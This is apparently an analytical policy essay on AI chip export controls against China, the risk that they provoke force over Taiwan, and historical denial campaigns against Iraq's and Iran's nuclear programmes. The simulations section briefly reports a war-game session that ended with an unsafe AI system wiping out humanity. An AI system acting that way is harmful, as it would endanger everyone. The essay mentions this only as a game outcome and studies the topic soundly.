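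Raschka's figures are a reason for caution in attributing the model gap to the controls. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though no export control kept chips from Amazon. A company's skill, priorities and choice of which models to release can produce a lag of this size on their own.

Resale prices are better evidence that the controls make compute scarcer and more expensive in China. Epoch notes that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if they could get enough good chips legally or from Huawei. These prices don't show how much the controls have weakened Chinese AI.

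### Controls that weaken without any change in policy

Even a control that works now may not keep working. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, models a government that wants to keep a dangerous AI capability from actors it does not trust, each of which compares the capability's value with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and the government has to watch or stop more of them.

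Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce, the cost halves every year, and an actor would pay up to $500 million for it. Without controls, the actor gets it after one year. If export controls quadruple the cost, the actor has to wait three years. After that, the controls still quadruple the cost but no longer keep the actor out. Making them twice as severe would add only one more year.

In Sytsma's model, the whole effort fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. He recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. He also advises governments to use the time to build defences, and to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models have spread.

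The model applies better to terrorists and small states than to China, because the United States wants a lead over China as well as control over particular capabilities. In the example, the restricted actor gets each new capability two years later than it otherwise would have. Controls can therefore preserve a lead even if they contain nothing permanently. A steady lead may be enough for the commitment problem, which depends on relative strength. It would not be enough if one capability, such as a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare, were so powerful that getting it a few months late made no difference.

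### The Cold War comparison

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, expect the chip controls to weaken for political reasons. They argue that CoCom struggled during the Cold War even though its members agreed that the Soviet Union threatened them and the Soviet economy was largely separate from theirs. Today's allies see China as a less direct threat than the Soviet Union was and have much more trade to lose. As the controls spread to more goods, allies also have more reason to defect.

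CoCom's controls also leaked. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, and investigators learned that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the machinery to mill them. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at absorbing and spreading the technology it did obtain. They think China is much better at this, and point to Huawei, which recovered from American sanctions and built its own operating system.

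Parts of this argument have good answers. The semiconductor industry has far narrower chokepoints than the industries that made most of the goods CoCom restricted, and even Lind and Mastanduno treat it as close to an ideal case for export controls. A smuggled milling machine can shape propellers for years, while an AI developer needs many thousands of chips and has to replace them as better ones arrive, so smugglers must keep succeeding. But Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

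A defender of the controls can also argue that delaying China is enough. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, said they had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The CIA later found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The gap between American and Chinese AI models is now much shorter than the lead Mountain described, though AI also changes faster. Lind and Mastanduno reply that a rival can be dangerous without catching up, since the Soviet Union remained a serious military threat for four decades while trailing in technology.

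### What failure would look like

If the controls stopped working, several measures would move together.

| Measure | Latest estimate | Sign that denial has stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI compute | About 10 percent | It rises for several half-years in a row while the rules stay the same |
| Smuggled and rented share of China's compute | Almost half | It falls because Chinese chips replace American ones |
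| Black-market price of restricted chips | Up to twice the manufacturer's price | It drops close to the legal price |
| Lag of open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | It shrinks to a month or two and stays there |

Any one of these indicators can be misleading. Distillation could close the model gap while the compute gap stayed wide, and the controls would still limit how many copies of a model China could run. A fall in smuggling could come from better policing. A lower black-market price might mean that Huawei's chips had become a real substitute, or that smugglers had become so efficient that the controls barely raised their costs. Washington can tighten enforcement against smugglers, but it cannot undo a working Chinese chip industry.

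The November 2026 rule tests how much rented compute mattered. If rented chips were keeping Chinese developers close, their lag on private tests should grow in the year after the February 2027 licence deadline. If it does not, they will have either found the compute elsewhere or needed less of it than American officials thought.

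## Taiwan: whether denial could lead the denied side to use force

If the controls do hold China back, China might respond with force. In the bargaining model, very severe sanctions can provoke their target into attacking. The most likely place for an attack is Taiwan, a self-governing island that China regards as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. The United States sells Taiwan arms and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned him that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

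### Taiwan's place in the chip supply

TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). The share is lower on broader definitions of "advanced". *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (Van Gerven) gives older figures from the research firm TrendForce, which put Taiwan at 68 percent of world capacity for chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer, and 80 percent of capacity that uses EUV machines. TrendForce expected the 68 percent to fall to 60 percent by 2027 as other countries built factories.

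OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first AI chip, but American AI companies also depend on other suppliers in Taiwan. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, uses 150 suppliers there. Trump has said he expects half of all chipmaking to be in the United States by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts the new American factories will make a difference in time, partly because they are short of workers and water.

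Chinese designers used to rely on the same factories. TSMC made Huawei's best processors until 2020, when American rules forced it to stop, and the 2022 controls barred it from making the most powerful Chinese AI chips. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026) reported in June that Taiwan's government was considering its own restrictions, although its leaders were uneasy about restraining an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market. Until then, Taiwan had not treated unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime.

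### Less to lose

Taiwanese leaders have sometimes argued that the chip industry protects the island, because a war that wrecked the factories would hurt China as well as its enemies. This idea is called the "silicon shield". An article in Lawfare suggests that denial could weaken the shield, because a country that can't buy TSMC's best chips loses less if the factories are destroyed.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* describes a more drastic proposal with the same problem. The scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested deterring China by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if it invades. They expected the loss of the plants to immobilise China's high-tech industries. The threat would deter China less if those industries had already learned to do without TSMC.

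The usual objection is that chips never held China back from attacking Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agricultural. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, also doubts that chips protect Taiwan, because Beijing might accept enormous economic losses if it thought it was about to lose the island for good. If they are right, the controls can't have removed much protection.

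This objection explains why China wants Taiwan better than it explains why China has waited. China can want Taiwan for reasons unrelated to money and still hold off because of the consequences of an invasion. Lost chips would be only one of these, alongside sanctions, casualties and the risk of nuclear war. The controls also do not cover most of the ordinary chips that China buys from Taiwan. Denial has probably given China somewhat less to lose from an invasion, but the reduction is small compared with the other consequences.

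### Seizing or disabling the plants

Denial could also give China a reason to take the factories. In 2022 a Chinese economist said that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had warned a year earlier that a Chinese takeover could move the United States from two generations ahead to two generations behind.

The captured factories would probably not work for long. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists what TSMC needs from abroad, including American design software, Japanese chemicals, and Dutch lithography machines that contain German light sources and optics. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced of these machines remotely. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has also said that the factories would not be productive after a capture, according to Tom's Hardware. China would also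 need TSMC's engineers, who might leave, refuse to work or quietly damage the equipment.

Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, describe a way around some of these problems. In their scenario, set in 2027, China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan, insurers warn ships away, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect shipping if Taiwan accepts. The factories stay intact, and foreign suppliers might keep serving them because cutting them off would badly damage the suppliers' home economies. Collins and Erickson call this scenario unlikely, and they suggest that Taiwan's government take a "golden share" in TSMC that would let it veto a sale.

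The argument that China could not run captured chip plants does not rule out an attack meant only to deprive the United States of them. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board". China could do that with missiles, without an invasion, and it would be a preventive attack by the denied side. Denial makes such an attack more tempting, because the United States would lose its main source of AI chips while China would lose chips it could no longer buy.

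Timing is the main weakness in Thompson's argument. A country with decisive AI would already own the chips that had produced it, and an attack on Taiwan would not damage its data centres. To stop the lead from growing, China would have to attack while the lead's importance was still uncertain, and so risk war with the United States over a forecast. Destroying TSMC would help China most if the contest depended on who could add chips fastest over several years, because Chinese factories could keep producing while American companies waited for new plants.

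### What China still has to import

China also depends on imports from countries other than Taiwan, and a war would cut off many of those imports. Pham and Scholten think this dependence deters China better than TSMC alone. No single country can supply everything a chip factory needs, and they expect a working Chinese EUV machine no earlier than 2030.

Pham and Scholten also think the United States is weakening this deterrent. Export controls push China to replace foreign inputs, and subsidies for American factories reduce what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan. They therefore recommend narrow controls that expire on a set date or have clear conditions for removal. They assume the danger of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming decades, and concede that someone who thinks it is concentrated in the next few years could reasonably prefer the largest possible lead now.

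In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, starts from the same idea but recommends the opposite policy. He wants tighter limits on the machines China uses to make chips and on the parts it needs to build such machines itself, so that China depends on imported chips for longer and is less confident of surviving a cut-off if it attacks Taiwan. He admits that export controls tend to delay a rival rather than stop it.

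The main disagreement is whether controls on equipment speed up or slow down Chinese self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the 2022 controls, and in 2014 it set a target of meeting 70 percent of its chip demand from its own factories by 2025. But a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy inferior domestic equipment that they would once have avoided, which gives Chinese toolmakers customers and experience. Controls do both, but nobody has measured the two effects well enough to say which is larger.

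Refusing to sell China finished chips directly reduces what it would lose in a war, while refusing to sell it the equipment to make them can increase that loss for as long as China fails to build its own. On this logic, selling chips freely and restricting the equipment would deter best, which is close to what the Trump administration tried with the H20 and H200. Beijing undermined that policy by discouraging purchases. Chinese regulators are now considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this as a sign that Beijing does not plan to seize TSMC's factories. The inference is fair, but companies that no longer used TSMC would also lose less if someone destroyed it.

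A threat to cut off supplies works only while China is still receiving them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so threatening to withhold them adds nothing. The United States and its allies can still threaten to cut off older machines, spare parts, servicing, chemicals and design software. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and allies stop servicing machines in China, Washington will have already carried out part of that threat in peacetime.

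### Economic models of decoupling and war

Economists have tried to measure how cutting trade affects the risk of war. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, studied Russia and Ukraine. In their model, two governments in a dispute negotiate a payment or concession to avoid war. Each knows its own cost of war better than the other does and has reason to understate it, so talks can fail even though peace would be better for both. The probability of a peaceful settlement is:

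(combined cost of war ÷ η)², up to a maximum of 1

Here η measures how uncertain the two sides are about each other. Anything that reduces what either country would lose in a war, including less trade between them, therefore makes war more likely.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. Mayer and colleagues estimate that this reduced the losses Ukraine would suffer in a war by nearly two percentage points of consumption but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points. In their model, the probability of full-scale war was 6 percent by 2021, and Russia began one the following year.

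The five points depend heavily on one assumption. Mayer and colleagues chose η so that the combined cost of war in 1995, the year after Russia and the West promised to respect Ukraine's borders, was just high enough to make peace certain. The formula then gives a 94 percent chance of peace after a fall of about 3 percent in that cost. If the cost in 1995 had been 5 percent above the level needed for certain peace, the same fall would have left the risk of war at zero. The estimate is therefore good evidence of the effect's direction but not of its size.

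Mayer and colleagues also compared unconditional sanctions with sanctions that apply only if the target invades. A credible threat in 2021 to impose the 2022 sanctions if Russia invaded would have cut the risk of war from 6 percent to 2.5 percent, and threatening the wider 2024 package would have cut it almost to zero. Sanctions imposed regardless of Russia's conduct raised the risk slightly, because they made Russia less dependent on trade that a war would interrupt. The October 2022 chip controls are also unconditional, since they apply whether or not China threatens Taiwan.

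Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, found that the probability of war between the United States and China was close to zero in most years from 1995 to 2020. In the VoxTalks podcast episode *The Safety Paradox*, Méjean estimates that raising American tariffs by 20 percentage points increases the probability of war by 2 percent. That is a large increase if it means two percentage points, but negligible if it means 2 percent of a number near zero. The model covers trade as a whole, without chips or Taiwan, and leaves out the commitment problem, so it can't show whether denying one crucial technology is more dangerous than an equally costly tariff.

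### Simulations

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams representing governments and companies compete to build advanced AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. TIME doesn't say by how much.

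Ross Gruetzemacher, who helps run the game, was the moderator, so the higher odds reflect his judgement and the rules, which assume that powerful and dangerous AI is only a few years away. The designers call the game a flawed way to predict the future. The Paris session ended with an AI system wiping out humanity, not with a war over Taiwan. One team had released the system without knowing whether it was safe. In 2022 Jake Sullivan began similar exercises on AGI inside the White House, but their details are classified.

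*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Taiwan often came up, but players only sometimes used military force over it before the final stage, and doing so seldom decided the game. Losing Taiwan's chips slowed AI development without stopping it and made the simulated world less stable. Attacks were more common near the end, when the side losing the race tried to stop the leader from finishing. These findings are three facilitators' impressions of their own game, but they fit Thompson's worry about a rival's decisive lead better than the idea that a chip ban alone would trigger an invasion.

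### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan's experience is the best-known case of a denied state choosing war. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. Within weeks this stopped American oil sales, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off trade. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, less if it fought. In September its leaders decided to prepare for war in case negotiations failed, and in December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to conquer South-East Asia, including the Dutch oil fields. China is less likely to respond this way because chips differ from oil. Japan could pump oil from the wells it captured, whereas a captured chip factory would soon need foreign parts and chemicals. Waiting also weakened Japan's navy as it used up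 its oil, while China's existing chips keep working and most of its weapons do not need the newest ones.

### China's response so far

Since 2022 China has responded to chip controls with economic and legal measures: it brought a case at the World Trade Organization, restricted rare earth exports and told companies to buy Chinese chips. Its largest military exercises around Taiwan have followed political events, such as Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te in May 2024. This suggests that Beijing treats the chip controls as part of its economic rivalry with Washington and Taiwan as a question of sovereignty.

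China's response to the controls so far is limited evidence of what Beijing would do under harsher denial. China has stayed within months of the leading American models and could still rent or smuggle much of the compute it lacked, so its leaders have not yet had to choose between using force and falling permanently behind. Defense Priorities warns that American efforts to deter China could make Beijing feel that it is running out of time to take Taiwan. Tighter chip controls would be more dangerous if they coincided with a rapid military build-up around Taiwan, because China's leaders might then expect to grow weaker in both technology and arms.

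## Iraq: a bombed reactor, a hidden programme and two wars

Between 1975 and 2003, foreign governments tried almost every method of stopping Iraq's nuclear programme. They refused to sell Iraq equipment, sabotaged equipment it had bought, bombed its reactor, cut off its trade, inspected its laboratories and finally invaded. Since the invasion, historians have used Iraqi sources that outsiders could not consult before, so they can compare what those governments feared with what Iraq was doing.

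### Denial and sabotage before the raid

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor. It would have made enough plutonium for five to eight nuclear warheads a year, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to sell a much less suitable research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building such a weapon and required it to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its declared nuclear sites.

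Israel asked France and the United States to stop the project, without success. In April 1979 its agents bombed the reactor's core while it awaited shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, writes that the bombs damaged the core but did not destroy it, and France went ahead with the sale. In 1980 Israel assassinated a leading scientist in the programme, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an introduction by the US National Security Archive. Iran bombed the reactor site that September, soon after its war with Iraq began, but hit only secondary buildings.

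France had meanwhile secretly taken technical measures to make the reactor and its fuel harder to use for weapons, and French officials told the US government about them. One was to irradiate the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle. It is unclear whether anyone told Israel. If nobody did, Israel decided to attack without knowing about some of the precautions already in place.

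On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid by saying that "another Holocaust would have happened" (Berenji 2025, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*). The UN Security Council condemned Israel, and the United States suspended deliveries of fighter aircraft for a few months. The raid was preventive rather than preemptive, since Iraq had no bomb and was years from having one.

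### What Osirak could have made

A reactor makes plutonium when the uranium inside it absorbs neutrons. To make enough for a bomb, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in and around Osirak's core, remove it, and extract the plutonium chemically. Osirak's core sat in a pool of ordinary water, a design that leaves few spare neutrons for making plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year, and they differ by a factor of eight. He puts the plutonium needed for the most compact kind of bomb at 5 kilograms. Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb that small, so the times below are minimums.

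| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The CIA also calculated that a full blanket of uranium around the core could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but it thought the IAEA or the French would notice. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that, even if Iraq evaded every inspection, building one bomb would most likely take it 10 to 30 years.

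Evading inspection would have been difficult. Making the plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and France could have stopped supplying fuel once it noticed. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could shut inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

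The fuel was a more direct danger. France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent, which can be used in a bomb without any plutonium. It sent about 12 kilograms in 1980, but other figures Reiter cites imply that a bomb needs roughly 18. French officials also wanted to replace this uranium with a new fuel enriched to only about 7 percent, which is useless for weapons.

Osirak still had some military value. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* describes the reactor's purpose as teaching Iraqi scientists what they would need to know if Iraq later acquired a better one outside IAEA supervision. Israel therefore had reason to suspect Iraq's long-term aims, but it greatly overestimated how soon Osirak could produce a weapon.

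### The hidden programme

Saddam reacted by making the weapons effort larger and secret. In September 1981 he brought back a man he had imprisoned, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, and told him to build a bomb. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing.

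Iraqi scientists also turned from plutonium to enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. They tried several techniques at once, as the United States had done in the 1940s. Enrichment is easier to hide than a reactor because it can take place in ordinary-looking buildings. The American team that searched Iraq after 2003, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2005), concluded that the loss of Osirak had compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment by the mid-1980s.

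Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in people and money. The former Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza claimed that 12,000 people were working on the weapon within six years, but David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written with him, came to believe that he exaggerated. All of these accounts describe rapid growth, but their totals are imprecise.

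Historians disagree more sharply about how much of a weapons programme Iraq had before 1981. According to Reiter, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but the evidence for that order is Hamza's memoir. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources and concluded that Israel's attack, which was meant to stop an Iraqi bomb, triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. She describes the earlier effort as directionless and disorganised.

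On 17 August 1981, ten years before Iraq's secret programme came to light, the US State Department's intelligence branch wrote in a classified assessment that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's research but might have increased its interest in a weapon. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes the assessment.

### How far denial slowed Iraq

France declined to rebuild Osirak, but Iraq found what it needed for enrichment in many other places. Reiter lists a Japanese streak camera and a German flash X-ray machine, both used to study very fast explosions, and a Yugoslav-built plant for separating uranium with magnets. Iraq mined uranium ore and imported more from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Perhaps most important, it obtained West German technology for centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest.

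Many of these goods had civilian uses, and the supplier countries had no joint rules covering most of them. They agreed on rules only in 1992, after inspectors showed how much Iraq had bought. Know-how was harder to keep from Iraq than finished goods, since a country that learns to build one centrifuge can try to build many more.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. Jafar estimated that the plant would be ready by 1993 or 1994. It would then have made about 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for a bomb every two years. Albright expected faster progress, with enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more every year from 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq also tried and failed to make a bomb from its French fuel before the coalition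 attacked in 1991.

Even with enough uranium, Iraq would still have had to finish the explosive lenses that squeeze a bomb's core and the device that starts the chain reaction, and to make the weapon small enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq "stood on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability, which is fair if the threshold means a few more years of work.

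Denial therefore delayed the programme without stopping it, but it was only one cause of the delay. Iraq was fighting an expensive war with Iran until 1988, Saddam had imprisoned two of his best scientists, and Braut-Hegghammer found "gross inefficiencies" in the secret programme. France's refusal in the 1970s to sell a gas-graphite reactor probably did more than the later controls. With that reactor, Iraq might have evaded inspectors and made several bombs a year, while Osirak would have needed years to make the plutonium for one. France could refuse the sale on its own, but stopping the purchases of the 1980s would have required many governments to watch many companies.

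### Whether the raid bought time

Supporters of the raid argue that it worked. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, wrote that it delayed Iraq just enough to keep it from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated the delay at up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, who made the most careful case, argued that without a reactor Iraq had to take up enrichment and ran into problems it could not solve. Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of this argument, that enrichment was harder and slower than the plutonium route.

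Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked that route anyway. He also points out that Tamsett assumed Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the highest estimate in the table. Since Iraq had not solved the problems of designing a bomb by 1991, it would not have had a weapon by then even with enough plutonium.

Reiter's argument is weakest on the late 1980s. Iraq had to let French technicians inspect the site only until 1989. If Osirak had survived and Iraq had started making plutonium then, it would have had about two years before the Gulf War. At the Iraqi scientists' estimate of 2 kilograms a year, it would have made 4 kilograms, too little for a bomb. At the French estimate, it would have made 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb if its designers had been ready. The IAEA would still have been inspecting and France would still have controlled the fuel, so the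 raid probably removed only a small risk of an Iraqi bomb by 1991.

Whatever time the raid bought was useful mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost, which Israel could not have planned on in 1981. The air force officer Peter Ford, in a study summarised by the History News Network, thought the raid had the one-time benefit of buying time and drawing attention to Iraq. In the bargaining model, too, delay helps only if something else changes before the delay ends. Fields thinks that without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq could have had a nuclear weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s, through a programme that foreign governments knew little about.

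It is harder to show that the raid alone led Iraq to hide its programme. Reiter concedes that strict inspections at Osirak might eventually have led Iraq to build a secret plant, but thinks the raid made this happen sooner. The Belfer Center's brief suggests that attacks are most likely to discourage states at an early stage of nuclear research, because starting again would be so costly. Iraq was at a fairly early stage in 1981, but it responded by spending far more. Its oil income and Saddam's personal control may explain why, but one case can't show how other states would behave.

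Force also helped to uncover the programme ten years later. The coalition's air strikes in 1991 badly damaged the Tuwaitha research centre, where Osirak had stood, but Reiter judges them less successful than the 1981 raid. Much of the programme survived because it was spread over sites that the coalition had not identified. UN inspectors found and dismantled it afterwards because Iraq had lost the war and had to accept inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. After Israel's raid in 1981, Saddam had still been free to decide what inspectors saw.

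### Sanctions and inspections after 1991

The inspectors' work effectively ended Iraq's nuclear programme, and the UN kept up a broad trade embargo to prevent its revival. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-1* calls the years from 1991 to 2003 the "containment era", when the United States also patrolled no-fly zones and occasionally bombed Iraqi targets. Containment cost the United States more than $1 billion a year, according to Mueller and Mueller's *Sanctions of Mass Destruction* (1999).

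Iraqis suffered much more. Mueller and Mueller reported UN estimates that the sanctions had contributed to hundreds of thousands of deaths and that infant mortality had risen from 3.7 to 12 percent, but warned that some estimates relied on Iraqi government reports. Surveys after 2003 found no comparable rise in child deaths, so the highest estimates were probably wrong. The embargo still seriously harmed civilians. Officials delayed syringes for half a year because Iraq might have used them to make anthrax, and blocked chlorine, which disinfects water, because it could also be used as a chemical weapon.

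Mueller and Mueller proposed replacing the embargo with export controls limited to goods that would help Iraq rearm, above all with nuclear weapons. They thought the West could bear the burden of such controls for decades. The UN moved in this direction in 2002 by letting most civilian goods through and reviewing only a list of items with possible military uses. Narrow controls are easier to sustain than an embargo and kill fewer people, but they are less reassuring to a government that fears any leak.

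### The invasion of 2003

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years. On 20 March 2003 the United States invaded. It found no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons that matched its warnings and no active programme to make them. Judged by the American government's stated reasons, the invasion was a preventive war against weapons programmes that denial and inspection had already stopped.

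Debs and Monteiro's theory says that the threat of attack deters states from arming openly, and that war comes from uncertainty about hidden arming. They argue that the decision to invade could still have been rational. An Iraqi bomb would have made it far harder to attack or overthrow Saddam, and a war against his weak army seemed likely to bring only small losses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also made American leaders more afraid of unlikely disasters and less willing to trust their intelligence agencies to spot a danger in time. Debs and Monteiro connect this with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which called for treating such dangers as if they were certain.

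The bargaining example used earlier shows how little suspicion this requires. In the original version, a state attacked if it put the probability q that its rival was secretly arming above 0.4. Now suppose the state loses only 0.02 in the fighting instead of 0.1, and an armed rival would later leave it with 0.1 of the prize instead of 0.4. Attacking is then worth 1.58 and waiting is worth 1.7 − 0.8q, so the state attacks if q is above 0.15.

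Debs and Monteiro use the same reasoning to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have bombarded South Korea in return, so a war there would have been far more destructive than in Iraq.

The political scientist David Lake disagrees, arguing that bias and self-deception caused the war, since American leaders ignored evidence that the weapons programmes had ended and did not seek the best information about what a war would cost. Debs and Monteiro concede that their theory can't explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so disastrous. This is a large gap, because the threshold for attacking depends mainly on that belief and on the expected cost of war, which American leaders badly underestimated.

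Some scholars doubt that weapons were the main reason for the 2003 invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into a security school, which puts the fear of weapons and terrorism first, and a hegemony school, which holds that the United States wanted to preserve and extend its dominance and spread liberal democracy. The hegemony school can point out that Congress made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, three years before the September 2001 attacks.

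### Why nobody believed that denial had worked

Iraq found it very hard to prove that it had disarmed. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that admitting more about past weapons and denying everything both made sanctions less likely to end. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a large store of hidden documents, including details of the attempt to use the French fuel. The documents helped inspectors finish their work, but also proved that Iraq had been lying to them for four years.

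Saddam also had reasons to be vague about his weapons. According to the American team that searched Iraq after the invasion, he wanted Iran, Israel and his domestic enemies to stay unsure of what he had. And the United States openly wanted to remove him, so he could not count on honesty to end the pressure.

The secret programme of the 1980s also made the inspectors' later findings less convincing, because IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq throughout that decade without noticing it. Suppose that in 2002 an American official thought there was a 50 percent chance that Iraq had a hidden programme. If the official believed inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding such a programme, a search that found nothing should have reduced the suspicion to about 9 percent, too low for an attack in the example above. If the official believed they had only a 50 percent chance, the suspicion should have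 fallen only to 33 percent, which is still high enough. The 1981 raid may have contributed to this distrust by giving Iraq a reason to hide its work and practice in hiding it.

The UN inspectors who returned in November 2002 had much wider powers than those of the 1980s and could go to any site they chose, so officials had good reason to trust them more. They found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. If American leaders mainly feared a hidden bomb, a few more months of inspections would have been an easy way to learn whether it existed. Their refusal to wait is better evidence for Lake or the hegemony school than for Debs and Monteiro. Debs and Monteiro could reply that Saddam would have let the inspectors in only while an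 army stood on his border, and that the United States could not keep one there indefinitely.

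## Iran: denial, sabotage, a deal and air strikes

Foreign governments used most of the same methods against Iran's nuclear programme as against Iraq's, but over more than four decades and with one large addition, a negotiated limit that inspectors could check. One possible reading is that governments moved to each harsher method because a milder one had failed. This is easier to test for Iran than for Iraq, because IAEA inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges and measured its uranium for most of the years from 2003 to 2025.

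### Refused reactors and smuggled centrifuges

Iran's nuclear programme began with Western help. The United States supplied a research reactor in Tehran in 1967, and a West German company began building two power reactors at Bushehr in 1975. After the Islamic revolution of 1979, most suppliers withdrew. The German company never returned to Bushehr, and France refused to deliver enriched uranium from a plant that Iran had helped to pay for. In the 1990s the US government persuaded Russia not to sell Iran a centrifuge plant. It also persuaded China not to sell Iran a plant that turns uranium into the gas used in centrifuges, but Iran already had the Chinese designs and built the plant itself at Isfahan.

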